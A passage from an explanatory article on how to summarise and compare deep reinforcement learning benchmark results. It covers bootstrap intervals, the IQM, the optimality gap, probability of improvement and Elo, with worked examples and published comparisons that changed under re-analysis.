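The intervals for the mean are far apart, so IMPALA-Macro would very probably lead again if the researchers repeated the training. But its lead depends on one game, James Bond, where it scored about 75,060 and IMPALA scored 1,740. With the usual reference scores, that game adds 4.8 to IMPALA-Macro's lead in the mean. The whole lead is 1.46, so IMPALA has the higher total over the other 55 games. The medians show no clear difference.

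Resampling runs shows how much a result might change with new training runs on the same games. To estimate how much it might change with other games, researchers must also resample the games. They draw 56 games at random from the 56, again with replacement, so some games appear more than once and others are missing. James Bond would be absent from about 36% of these resamples.

Resampling games usually gives a much wider interval than resampling runs, because scores differ far more between games than between runs of the same game. In the example with three games, the mean scores for each game are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.6. Resampling only these means gives an interval of 0.20 to 1.60 for the overall mean, compared with 0.47 to 1.24 from resampling runs. The ANO agent of Zhang and colleagues had a mean of 3.86 and a standard deviation of 9.23 over 40 games. Resampling its games would give the mean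 a standard deviation of about 9.23/√40, or 1.46, and a 95% interval of very roughly 1 to 7. More runs per game would barely narrow this interval, because most of the variation is between games.

Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern on Atari 200M, where resampling games as well as runs made the intervals much wider. They suggest resampling games when there are only one or two runs of each, as in their MuZero results, because one run can't show how much another might differ. The method treats the suite as a random sample from a larger population of games. Nobody chose the Atari games that way, so the interval shows how sensitive a score is to the choice of games but can't guarantee a result on new ones.

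In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) measured how far coverage can fall when researchers leave out a source of variation. They studied AI agents that operate phone apps. Each app in their benchmark has several scenarios, such as sending an email, and each scenario has many configurations with different data, colours or starting screens. The agent attempts each configuration several times. These attempts, called rollouts, all use the same trained model, unlike the training runs on Atari.

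D'Oro and colleagues simulated 200 experiments with 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three rollouts of each. They based the success rates and the amount of variation on real evaluations. Coverage depended heavily on what they resampled:

| What the bootstrap resampled | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | 17% |
| Rollouts and configurations | 56% |
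| Rollouts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

The simulated experiments had 9,720 rollouts each, so chance in individual rollouts gives the overall success rate a standard deviation of at most 0.005. But success rates varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Averaging over 120 scenarios reduces this to 0.25/√120, or 0.023, which is still more than four times as large. An interval based only on rollouts therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty about how the agent would do in other scenarios. D'Oro and colleagues did not resample the apps, because they had selected them deliberately and wanted each to count equally.

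The 17% is therefore a reason to avoid intervals that resample only runs when making claims about other games, but it is not evidence against using them on Atari for claims about the same games.

Confidence intervals that ignore variation between training runs can fail in a similar way. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) simulates comparisons of two equally good training methods on a set of test images. When training runs varied a lot, intervals made by resampling only the images contained the true difference about 53% of the time, however many runs were averaged. Resampling the runs as well raised this coverage to 83.5% with two runs per method and to 94–95% with five to eight. The image-only interval is valid for comparing two particular trained models, but not for comparing training methods.

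## Other summary numbers and what each leaves out

More runs narrow the intervals around the mean and median, but they don't change what the two numbers measure. Researchers have proposed several other summaries that respond to different parts of the score distribution. Here is what they give for the invented methods A, B and C, with nine scores each:

| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
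| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| Optimality gap, target 1 (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Optimality gap, target 2 (lower is better) | 1.11 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| Mean rank among the three (lower is better) | 1.83 | 1.56 | 2.61 |
| Elo rating relative to A | 0 | +75 | −212 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 1.46 | 0 |

B ranks first under all the new summaries. The order of A and C varies by summary, because A has a few high scores and C has fewer weak ones.

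### The interquartile mean

The interquartile mean (IQM) pools all K scores from every game and run, sorts them, and drops the lowest and highest quarters. If k is K/4 rounded down, then:

IQM = [x(k+1) + x(k+2) + … + x(K−k)] / (K − 2k)

With nine scores, k is 2 and the middle five remain:

- A: (0.1 + 0.2 + 1 + 1.2 + 1.5) / 5 = 0.80
- B: (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1.1 + 1.2) / 5 = 1.04
- C: (0.1 + 0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.80

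The mean, IQM and median are all trimmed means. The mean trims nothing, the IQM trims a quarter of the scores from each end, and the median trims almost half. The IQM's value can still be outside the range between the other two. A's IQM of 0.80 is below both its median and its mean.

With one score for each of 57 Atari games, the IQM drops the 14 highest and 14 lowest scores and averages the other 29. For Rainbow's scores in the table of Gruslys and colleagues, this gives 290%, compared with a median of 231% and a mean of 1,465%. Video Pinball no longer affects the result. But the 14 lowest scores are also all of Rainbow's scores below the human reference, so its IQM would still be 290% if it had scored zero in every one of those games.

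The IQM does fall when an agent fails in many games. If Rainbow had scored zero in all 28 games below its median, the median would not change, but the IQM would fall to 215%. A single failure in a game from the middle half also lowers the IQM, though only a little. If B's score of 1.2 fell to 0, one of its scores of 0.9 would move into the middle five, and the IQM would drop from 1.04 to 0.98, the same drop as if the 1.2 had fallen only to 0.9.

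In return, the IQM varies less than the median from one set of runs to another. On Atari 100k with ten runs per game, it averages 130 of the 260 scores, while the median uses the values of only two task means. Agarwal and colleagues found much narrower confidence intervals for the IQM than for the median. With three runs per game, its bias for the agent SPR was about an eighth of the median's. Trimming improves precision when scores have heavy tails, as on Atari, but the ordinary mean is more precise when scores are normally distributed.

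Pooling runs also makes the IQM differ from the usual median, which is taken over task means. In the earlier example, where every game had two runs at 0 and one at 6, the usual median is 2. Five sixths of the middle half of the pooled scores are zeros, so the IQM is 1.0. When a paper's IQM is below its median, the cause may be unreliable training, which averaging each game's runs first would hide.

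The main objection to the IQM is that it drops the lowest quarter of scores, which may include the hardest games and the failed runs that readers often most want to know about. Agarwal and colleagues write that no single metric is sufficient, and they recommend reporting the IQM with a performance profile, the optimality gap and the probability of improvement. Agarwal and Castro point out that both the IQM and the optimality gap can be read as areas on the profile. To measure progress on the hardest tasks, Agarwal and colleagues also suggest the mean of the lowest quarter of the runs. Calculated from the lowest two scores, this mean is 0 for A and C and 0.85 for B.

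This answers the objection if a paper also reports the other results. A reader who sees only the IQM can't tell A from C or know that either method failed.

### The optimality gap

The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target γ:

optimality gap = average of max(γ − x, 0)

With a target of 1, A's shortfalls are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.8, which total 3.7. Dividing by nine gives a gap of 0.41. B's shortfalls total 0.4 and C's total 3.0, so their gaps are 0.04 and 0.33.

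These are the capped means subtracted from 1. For a score x between 0 and 1, the capped score is x and the shortfall is 1 − x. For a score above 1, the capped score is 1 and the shortfall is 0. The two add up to 1 in either case, so averaging over all the scores gives:

optimality gap = 1 − capped mean

The optimality gap equals 1 minus the capped mean unless a score is negative. The capped mean counts a negative score as 0, while the optimality gap counts the whole shortfall from 1. In the comparison on ten hard Atari games, DreamerV3 had a higher capped mean than Rainbow, 0.52 against 0.43. But it scored −1.01 in Skiing, a shortfall of 2.01, which made its optimality gap slightly worse than Rainbow's, 0.58 against 0.57.

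The choice of target can also change the order. With a target of 1, C beats A because C has fewer weak scores. With a target of 2, A beats C because A's two best scores meet the target, while C falls short by at least 1 in every game. The order switches at a target of about 1.18. If the target is above every score, the optimality gap is the target minus the mean, so it ranks methods in the same order as the mean.

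Agarwal and colleagues consider a target of γ = 1 sensible when a score of 1 represents human performance or the highest possible score. If there is no natural target, they suggest plotting the gap divided by γ for a range of γ values.

On a suite where scores run from 0 to 1, such as the DeepMind Control Suite, the optimality gap with a target of 1 is just 1 minus the mean, so it adds no information. It is also uninformative when the target is too easy. When Agarwal and colleagues measured Procgen scores relative to PPO, all the other methods did better than PPO overall, so those methods had small gaps and most of the differences between them were above the target.

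### The probability of improvement

The IQM and the optimality gap summarise one method at a time. The probability of improvement compares two methods game by game. If method X has N runs on a game and method Y has K, there are N × K ways to pair a run of X with a run of Y. Each pair counts 1 if X scored higher, ½ if they tied and 0 if Y scored higher. Dividing the total by the number of pairs gives the Mann–Whitney estimate for that game:

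P(X beats Y on game m) = (sum over all pairs) / (N × K)

The probability of improvement of algorithm X over algorithm Y is the fraction of run pairs, one run from each algorithm, in which X scores higher, calculated for each game and then averaged over the games. If X's runs on a game score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and Y's score 0.3 and 0.4, X wins four of the six pairs and the value for that game is 0.67.

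Calculating the probability of improvement for A, B and C requires knowing which scores come from the same game. Suppose that sorting each method's nine scores from lowest to highest puts the games in the same order for all three methods. Then A beats B in four games, loses in four and ties in one, so its probability of improvement over B is 0.50. The probability is 0.67 for A over C and 0.94 for B over C.

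A and B differ greatly despite the result of 0.50. In the four games that A loses, it scores between 0 and 0.2 and B scores at least 0.8. In three of the four that A wins, its lead is between 0.1 and 0.7. The measure counts narrow and large wins equally, so, as Agarwal and colleagues note, it can't distinguish a method that improves on every task by 1% from one that improves by 100%.

Probability of improvement measures how likely a researcher is to see a better score on a randomly chosen game after switching methods. Unlike the mean, it does not depend on the scale of the reference scores, so Video Pinball cannot carry more weight than Pong. A confidence interval that excludes 0.5 indicates a real difference between the methods, but the difference may be tiny.

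Pairwise comparisons do not always produce a ranking of algorithms. Across three games, algorithm X can beat Y in two, Y can beat Z in two, and Z can beat X in two.

### Mean rank and Elo

Mean rank and Elo ratings turn comparisons like these into one number per method. To get the mean rank, researchers rank all the methods on each game and average each method's ranks. A method's mean rank equals 1 plus the sum of the shares of games that each rival wins against it, with ties counted as half. B wins half the games against A, and C wins a third, so A's mean rank is 1 + 0.50 + 0.33 = 1.83.

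Elo ratings come from chess. A rating difference of d points corresponds to this probability of winning:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated agent wins. Gruslys and colleagues treated each Atari game as a match that the agent with more points won, added up the wins over 57 games, and fitted ratings to the results. Every game has the same weight, so swapping two agents' scores on any one game changes their mean ranks and Elo ratings.

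Mean rank and Elo rating both depend on which methods are compared. If only A and B are compared, they have the same Elo rating and a mean rank of 1.5 each. Adding C puts B ahead of A by 0.28 in mean rank and 75 Elo points, because C does better against A than against B. A's and B's own scores haven't changed. The shift may be reasonable, but it means that ratings from different papers aren't comparable.

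The agents that Gruslys and colleagues compared include two pairs whose order changes:

| Agent | Median | Mean rank | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling network | 1.51 | 5.19 | 143 |
| Dueling network with prioritised replay | 1.72 | 5.44 | 126 |
| Rainbow | 2.31 | 3.63 | 270 |
| Reactor, 500 million frames | 2.30 | 3.47 | 280 |

Adding prioritised replay to the dueling network raised its median but worsened its mean rank and Elo rating. Rainbow and Reactor are effectively tied. Their medians are almost the same, and although Reactor has a better mean rank and Elo rating, its lead of 10 Elo points corresponds to winning only 51% of games. The full table of scores gives 29 wins for Reactor and 28 for Rainbow, which shows the tie more clearly than the ratings do. Reactor also trained on two and a half times as many frames as Rainbow.

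Three of the eleven competitors were versions of Reactor, so every other agent's rank depended heavily on how well it did against that one design. The competitors also included random play and the human reference.

### The geometric mean

The geometric mean multiplies the M scores and takes the M-th root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms:

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_M)^(1/M)

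Doubling the score in any one game has the same effect on the geometric mean, whether the score goes from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 10 to 20, so very high scores dominate it less than they do the ordinary mean. B's geometric mean is 1.46, compared with an ordinary mean of 4.0.

But one score of zero makes the product zero, so A and C both get 0 whatever they score in the other games. Negative scores are worse, because they have no logarithm. Zero and negative scores are common because agents often do no better than random play in hard Atari games.

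Replacing zeros with a small number doesn't solve the problem. A's geometric mean is 0.39 if its two zeros become 0.01, and 0.23 if they become 0.001. Another fix is to add 1 to every score, take the geometric mean, and subtract 1 again. This gives A 1.23 if the scores are written as fractions, but 0.39 if they are written as percentages, because the added 1 is then only one percentage point. Both fixes need an arbitrary constant, which can affect the result more than the agent's play does. The geometric mean is better suited to measurements that are always well above zero, such as running times, than to human-normalised scores.

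### Second by one measure, fifth by another

*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a method's rank depends on whether scores are summarized by the IQM or the median. SUN helps an agent explore by choosing goals that are both rarely visited and within reach. The main version multiplies a novelty score by a reachability score, and one variant adds them. Two other variants keep the multiplication, but one chooses goals once per episode and the other reconsiders them at every step. AdaGoal and DISCOVER are competing methods.

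The main comparison covers 13 environments, including mazes and simulated robots, with 20 runs in each. A run's score is the share of the environment that the agent had visited, averaged over the course of training. The medians below are calculated from the published average for each environment:

| Method | IQM | Place by IQM | Median | Place by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN, main version | 0.860 | 1 | 0.870 | 1 |
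| SUN, additive | 0.841 | 2 | 0.825 | 5 |
| SUN, per-step | 0.835 | 3 | 0.826 | 4 |
| SUN, episodic | 0.825 | 4 | 0.849 | 3 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 5 | 0.858 | 2 |
| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 6 | 0.784 | 6 |
| Random exploration | 0.402 | 7 | 0.282 | 7 |

Yang and colleagues explain that the additive variant collapses in some runs of the two hardest mazes. The IQM trims those runs, while the median is based on averages that include them. The scores for individual environments show that only one of the two mazes, PointMaze-H, affects the median. The additive variant averaged 0.774 there, against the main version's 0.939. If it had matched the main version in that maze, its median would have been 0.869 and it would have come second. In AntMaze-H, it averaged 0.091 against 0.323, but both scores are too low for the difference to move the median.

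The additive variant is only 0.001 behind the per-step variant in the median. The difference between fourth and fifth place is negligible, but second and fifth place differ by 0.033.

AdaGoal moves the other way, from fifth by IQM to second by median. Yang and colleagues attribute this to AdaGoal being weak but stable. The median also doesn't reflect how weak it is in half the environments. AdaGoal trails the main version by 0.16 to 0.28 in four of them, but all four scores are below its median, so the two medians differ by only 0.012. The IQM is more informative about AdaGoal here, although the median shows more about the additive variant's failures.

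AdaGoal's IQM is clearly higher than DISCOVER's, with 95% intervals of 0.782 to 0.791 and 0.728 to 0.755 respectively. But its probability of improvement over DISCOVER is 0.51, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.57, which doesn't show that either method wins more often. Two of DISCOVER's clearest wins are in the ant mazes, where many scores are so low that the IQM discards them.

The same experiments show how little the size of a win matters to this measure. In the environment FourRoomStuck, the main version of SUN averaged 0.997 and AdaGoal averaged 0.994. Scores varied so little between runs that, if they were roughly normally distributed, a run of SUN would still beat a run of AdaGoal about 90% of the time. In MountainCar, the averages were 0.645 and 0.481, and SUN would win almost every time. The two environments add nearly the same amount to the probability of improvement, although the gain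 in MountainCar is more than 50 times as large.

The main version ranks first by the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap, so the choice of summary doesn't affect the paper's central claim. It affects only the order of the other methods.

### Metric, data and tuning in 160,000 runs

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, compared the choice of metric with other choices that can change which method wins. They studied ten methods that learn only from recorded behaviour, and trained 162,864 policies on 114 datasets. They normalised each score so that 0 is random play and 1 is the average result in the recorded data. For the aggregate scores, they averaged the scores from the best quarter of the settings they tried for each method and dataset.

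The metric changed the winner in some groups of datasets. One group, Kitchen, has three datasets in which a simulated robot arm does kitchen tasks. ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, had the highest IQM, but Decision Transformer had the lowest optimality gap:

| Kitchen dataset | ACT | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.917 | 1.028 |
| Mixed | 2.521 | 2.065 |
| Partial | 2.949 | 2.634 |
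| **IQM** | 2.129 | 1.909 |
| **Optimality gap** | 0.028 | 0.000 |

Only Decision Transformer reached the target on all three datasets, but ACT did better on the two where both methods were far above it. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores. A quarter of three scores rounds down to zero, so here the IQM drops nothing and equals the mean, which leaves it with no protection against outliers.

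Omi and colleagues also define the IQM slightly differently, as the average of all scores from the lower quartile to the upper quartile, including ties. This definition counts all five of C's scores of 1, so its IQM is 0.86 instead of 0.80. Such ties are common on suites with a maximum score.

The choice of datasets changed the winner more often. ACT led on the full set of 57 datasets for continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets at each of several sizes. A method other than ACT ranked first by both the IQM and the optimality gap in 24.7% of the subsets with 10 datasets, 20.8% of those with 15 and 15.5% of those with 20. They also searched the subsets and found some with 10 to 12 datasets that put ACT, Decision Transformer or BCQ clearly in first place. BCQ is an older method that stays close to the actions in the data. A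 published comparison with 12 datasets could therefore favour any of the three without looking unusually small.

These percentages probably understate the problem for new tasks. Every subset comes from the same 57 datasets, so as subsets grow, their rankings must eventually match the full set's. Rankings carried over poorly between datasets from different sources, such as humans, scripted programs and trained agents. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged only 0.17 between IQM rankings from different sources, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes.

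Tuning also had a large effect. When Omi and colleagues used settings based on the original papers, BCQ was ahead of another method, IQL, on 49 shared datasets. After tuning, IQL was ahead on both the IQM and the optimality gap. In a separate test of six methods in 25 environments, the IQM was 0.47 with a software library's default settings and 0.93 with full tuning. On the 28 MuJoCo datasets, which are simulated robot tasks, seven of the ten methods had IQMs between 1.017 and 1.035. Differences that small could easily reflect how thoroughly the researchers tuned each method.

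In continuous control, most of the gain came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried, but the ranking of the methods took longer to settle. A researcher who stops at that point can have good settings for every method and still rank them incorrectly.

Confidence intervals based on repeated runs don't cover the uncertainty that comes from the choice of settings. Omi and colleagues examined 731 combinations of method and dataset, and in 92% of them, scores varied more between settings than between runs with the same settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so the problem is worst when researchers have tried only a few settings. The 92% may not apply to the usual Atari tests, where a method keeps the same settings on every game. But a baseline with poor settings would still distort those comparisons, and extra runs would measure its score more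 precisely without correcting the distortion.

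## Published comparisons that changed under re-analysis

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues re-examined published comparisons on Atari 100k, Atari 200M, Procgen and the DeepMind Control Suite. For Atari 100k, they retrained the agents, with 100 runs per game. For the other benchmarks, they mainly used individual run scores from the original researchers or a public code library. A few rankings reversed, but many more turned out to be undecided.

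### DER and OTR on Atari 100k

DER (Data-Efficient Rainbow) and OTR (Overtrained Rainbow) both adapt Rainbow to learn from little data. DER changes Rainbow's settings, while OTR updates the network eight times after every step instead of once every four steps. Kielak (2020) introduced OTR in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* to argue that SimPLe, an agent that trains inside a learned simulation of the game, owed its efficiency to extra updates and not to the simulation. Kielak reported a median for OTR more than 10 percentage points above SimPLe's. The lead is only 6 points in the table below, mostly because the table uses different reference scores.

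The table comes from *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), which introduced SPR. The last two columns use a second scale, where 1 equals DQN's score after 50 million steps.

| Method | Runs per game | Mean, human scale | Median, human scale | Mean, DQN scale | Median, DQN scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 5 | 0.443 | 0.144 | 0.232 | 0.118 |
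| DER | 5 | 0.285 | 0.161 | 0.239 | 0.142 |
| OTR | 5 | 0.264 | 0.204 | 0.197 | 0.103 |
| CURL | 20 | 0.381 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.142 |
| DrQ | 5 | 0.357 | 0.268 | 0.171 | 0.131 |
| SPR | 10 | 0.704 | 0.415 | 0.510 | 0.361 |

OTR has a higher published human-normalised median, the number most papers compared, than DER (0.204 versus 0.161). After running each method 100 times, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that DER may be the better method. Medians from five runs vary enough that chance could have produced the published ranking.

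DER already led in the other three columns. It was also ahead in 14 of the 26 games in the raw scores that *CURL* (2020) lists for both methods. OTR's median is the average of its scores in Boxing and Up'n Down, and DER's is the average of its scores in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, so the published lead depended on four scores. The SPR paper itself called the median unreliable, partly because only a handful of games typically influence it.

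The new result has its own weakness, because Agarwal and colleagues found no public code for DER or OTR on this benchmark and wrote their own versions. They also changed one of DER's settings, counting rewards over 10 steps instead of 20 before using the agent's estimate of later rewards. Their DER may therefore perform somewhat better or worse than the published one.

### Taking the best score: CURL and SUNRISE

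CURL adds a second task to DER, in which the network learns to match two different crops of the same screen images. *CURL* reported a median of 17.5% against DER's 16.1%, and a mean of 38.1% against 28.5%. It used 20 runs per game, far more than most papers at the time.

CURL's published score for each run was the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it did far better than the published CURL results. When they scored both methods at the end of training, DER also did much better than CURL in the new runs. By then, the SPR paper had already repeated CURL's published figures in a table whose caption says that results come from the end of training.

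A maximum is biased upward because it favors measurements with positive errors. Suppose an agent's true level is 100 points and each evaluation has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. A single evaluation averages 100, but the best of ten averages 115. Averaging the best-of-ten scores from 20 runs does not remove this bias; it only estimates 115 more precisely. The bias increases with the noise. For an equally good agent with a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten would average 103, so the less stable agent would appear to be 12 points better.

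Some trained agents' scores fluctuate much more than others'. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) measured this fluctuation over each agent's last 20 evaluations. The typical standard deviation was between 5.1 and 21.0 points for two versions of DQN, but at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. If the fluctuations were independent, taking the best of the 20 evaluations would add roughly 10 to 39 points to DQN's score and only about 1 to the other method's. The paper smooths the scores instead of taking the best one.

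Some of the rise may be real, because an agent can play better halfway through training than at the end. Researchers can separate real improvement from luck by saving the best version of the agent and testing it again on new episodes, as van Hasselt and colleagues did with Double DQN. The comparison is then fair if they do the same for every method.

*SUNRISE* (2020) took a maximum over settings for its method, which trains five agents together and uses their disagreement to guide exploration. It reported improving on a data-efficient version of Rainbow in almost all of the 26 games. The listed scores give it a median of 0.36 against 0.12 for that baseline, and a mean of 0.43 against 0.29. The baseline is meant to be DER, but DER's median in the SPR paper is 0.161. That difference of about 0.04 is roughly three times CURL's claimed lead over DER.

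Agarwal and colleagues report that SUNRISE tried eight settings with three runs each and kept the best average separately for every game. To measure the effect of this selection alone, they gave DER a dummy setting that had no effect and picked the best of its eight values in each game. This accounted for much of SUNRISE's gain. If scores are normally distributed, picking the best of eight three-run averages raises the expected score by about 0.8 standard deviations of a single run. The expected score rises in every game, so averaging over 26 games doesn't cancel the effect.

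Researchers who report the best of several versions, on the grounds that a practitioner could do the same, are testing the whole procedure, including the selection, and must repeat all of it to measure its performance. Agarwal and colleagues make this point in reply to a similar argument about runs. For SUNRISE, one repetition means 24 runs per game, or 2.4 million steps on a benchmark designed around 100,000. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) tunes one setting on Alien and Amidar and then fixes it for all 26 games, so the tuning can favour only those two.

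### Atari 200M

Agarwal and colleagues could not feasibly repeat the 100 runs per game on Atari 200M, so they used existing runs on 55 games. They had five runs per game for most methods, three for Munchausen-IQN (M-IQN) and 11 for DreamerV2. All the games used "sticky actions", meaning the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action so that an agent can't rely on a memorised sequence.

"Munchausen Reinforcement Learning" claimed a higher median for M-IQN than for Dopamine Rainbow, the version of Rainbow in Google's Dopamine code library. The 95% intervals overlap so much that these runs don't establish a lead for either method. The result also doesn't apply directly to the original Rainbow, because the Dopamine version leaves out three of its components. The original Rainbow's scores came from a single run per game, without sticky actions.

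The second comparison was between DQN and C51, which predicts a distribution of future rewards instead of an average. Researchers generally considered C51 much better. But when DQN used Adam, a newer rule for adjusting network weights, its confidence intervals and performance profile overlapped substantially with C51's. Part of C51's lead over the 2015 version of DQN may therefore come from a better optimiser.

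The methods also ranked differently by median, interquartile mean (IQM) and optimality gap. Newer methods generally improved on average but seemed to do worse in games below human level. The evidence for this weakness came from the optimality gap, though a reader might also suspect it from a mean far above the median. Even DreamerV2, with 11 runs per game, had wide intervals, and its profile crossed M-IQN's several times at scores below 8.

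### Procgen and the DeepMind Control Suite

Agarwal and colleagues compared pairs of methods on Procgen in which one had been reported as better than the other. They estimated that method's probability of improvement from ten runs on each of the 16 games. UCB-DrAC, which automatically chooses how to alter the training images, had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, which replays the most useful training levels. This does not support the claim that UCB-DrAC is better. Several other claimed improvements had probabilities of 50–70%.

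A probability of 60% can still reflect a real improvement, because it is the chance that one run of the method outscores one run of the other, not the chance that the method is better on average. If scores in a game are normally distributed and equally variable, 60% corresponds to a lead of 0.36 standard deviations in mean score, and 70% to a lead of 0.74. These leads are modest, and someone who trains each method once would often see the worse one score higher.

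Researchers usually compared methods on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, after 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Agarwal and colleagues examined nine methods and found that most did not consistently rank above the methods they were reported to beat. They concluded that many of the reported improvements were spurious, which is a stronger claim than overlapping intervals can support.

The results after 100,000 steps in *SUNRISE* include a claim that holds up and one that doesn't. RAD and DrQ both train on altered images. The scores are averages over five runs, with standard deviations:

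| Task | SUNRISE | RAD | DrQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, spin | 905 ± 57 | 811 ± 146 | 901 ± 104 |
| Cartpole, swing | 591 ± 55 | 373 ± 90 | 759 ± 92 |
| Reacher, easy | 722 ± 50 | 567 ± 54 | 601 ± 213 |
| Cheetah, run | 413 ± 35 | 381 ± 79 | 344 ± 67 |
| Walker, walk | 667 ± 147 | 641 ± 89 | 612 ± 164 |
| Cup, catch | 633 ± 241 | 666 ± 181 | 913 ± 53 |
| **Mean** | 655 | 573 | 688 |

SUNRISE beats DrQ in four of the six tasks, one of them by 4 points, but DrQ has the higher mean. A rough 95% interval for DrQ's lead runs from −35 to 100, so these results don't show which is better. SUNRISE's mean is 82 points higher than RAD's, with an interval of about 20 to 145, so it probably is an improvement on average. The paper's statement that it improved on RAD in every task is wrong for Cup, catch.

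A stronger baseline can also change a comparison. *CURL* reported a median score after 100,000 steps that was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, an agent that plans with a learned model. For the re-analysis, Dreamer's developers supplied results using settings tuned for learning from little data. The original Dreamer paper had not used those settings.

### What held up

SPR remained ahead of DER on Atari 100k, and with enough runs the difference was statistically clear. Its lead over DrQ became smaller. The published medians differ by 0.147, but in the re-analysis SPR's average lead over DrQ(ε) was 0.08. DrQ(ε) corrects an unusual choice in the DrQ code, which made the agent pick a random action 5% of the time during testing. Max Schwarzer and Aaron Courville worked on both SPR and the re-analysis, but the team published every run so that others could check the result.

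DrQ(ε) also probably improves on DER. On Procgen, all five newer methods did better overall than PPO. The comparisons that failed were mostly between methods with similar scores, or between scores measured in different ways.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) noted that every deep reinforcement learning paper in an earlier review used five runs or fewer. Some papers averaged only their best runs, which is another way of scoring by the maximum.

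The share of papers that now report intervals is hard to estimate. Jordan and colleagues surveyed papers from 2022, but they counted the kinds of experiment, not how the papers reported uncertainty. Individual papers show that the IQM with bootstrap intervals has become a familiar format, but those papers are not a random sample.

A question about error bars on one conference checklist may have improved reporting, as Agarwal and colleagues hoped it would. Two papers from 2026 answer it by following their recommendations. *CIG* (2026), on exploration, uses five runs and reports the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals, plus the mean and median. It calls this the "community accepted way" to get statistically significant results, although an interval can also show that a result is not significant. *XQCfD* (2026), on learning with earlier data, uses ten runs and reports 80% intervals, from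 the 10th to the 90th percentile. These are about two thirds as wide as 95% intervals from the same runs, so its results can look more precise than those of a paper using the usual 95%.

The same tools are also used outside games. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the IQM, bootstrap intervals, performance profiles and probability of improvement to network throughput. *SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of cooperating agents using intervals, profiles and average ranks. It covers only five tasks, so its results may depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

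Some papers test differences directly instead of checking whether intervals overlap. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) resamples the runs 2,000 times and counts how often a competitor matches or beats the best method. But some of its figures divide each score by the best interquartile mean (IQM) in the comparison, so those scores depend on which methods are included.

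The number of runs has changed less than the choice of summary statistic. *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) uses five runs and reports plain means with 95% intervals. Its scores are success rates on six robot tasks, so no task can dominate the mean as Video Pinball does on Atari. *CRAX* uses ten runs for its main results, and its intervals still extend about 5% of the average score to either side on the easiest tasks and about 30% on the hardest.

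In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games, such as a version of Freeway in which the cars stand still. They evaluated only three trained agents per method, but they were looking for a large effect. Most of the changes made the games no harder for people, yet the IQM of every method fell considerably. These results weaken the claim that an agent with a high human-normalised score has learned to play as a human does, though they don't cast doubt on the original scores.

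Large numbers of runs are practical mainly when training takes little compute. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses 50 runs and compares methods in pairs that start from the same random seed. Pairing reduces noise if the same seeds are lucky for both methods. It would probably help less on Atari, where Agarwal and colleagues found little correlation between two sets of DER runs with identical seeds.

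*What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, calculates how many runs a small improvement requires. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the standard formula is:

runs per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. The paper measured a σ of about 5 percentage points. At that level, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. According to the paper, most of its own 2-point gains had not been defensible by this standard. The formula applies to a single score. An average over many games varies less, so detecting a difference of the same size takes fewer runs per game.

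A confidence interval describes only the average. For readers who care how each trained agent will behave, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends tolerance intervals, which estimate the range containing a given share of individual runs. More runs shrink a confidence interval towards a single point, but a tolerance interval stays wide if the agents differ.

Rankings have continued to change under re-analysis since 2021. In the study by Omi and colleagues, for example, tuning put IQL ahead of BCQ. Some researchers now recheck their own results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) first compared five methods with three runs each, then added six more runs per method in all four environments. The paper's method, PBRR, kept an IQM at least as high as every competitor's from the second round of feedback onward, but some differences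 were still not statistically significant. The rounds all come from the same nine runs per method, so PBRR's lead across them is weaker evidence than the same lead across independent runs would be.
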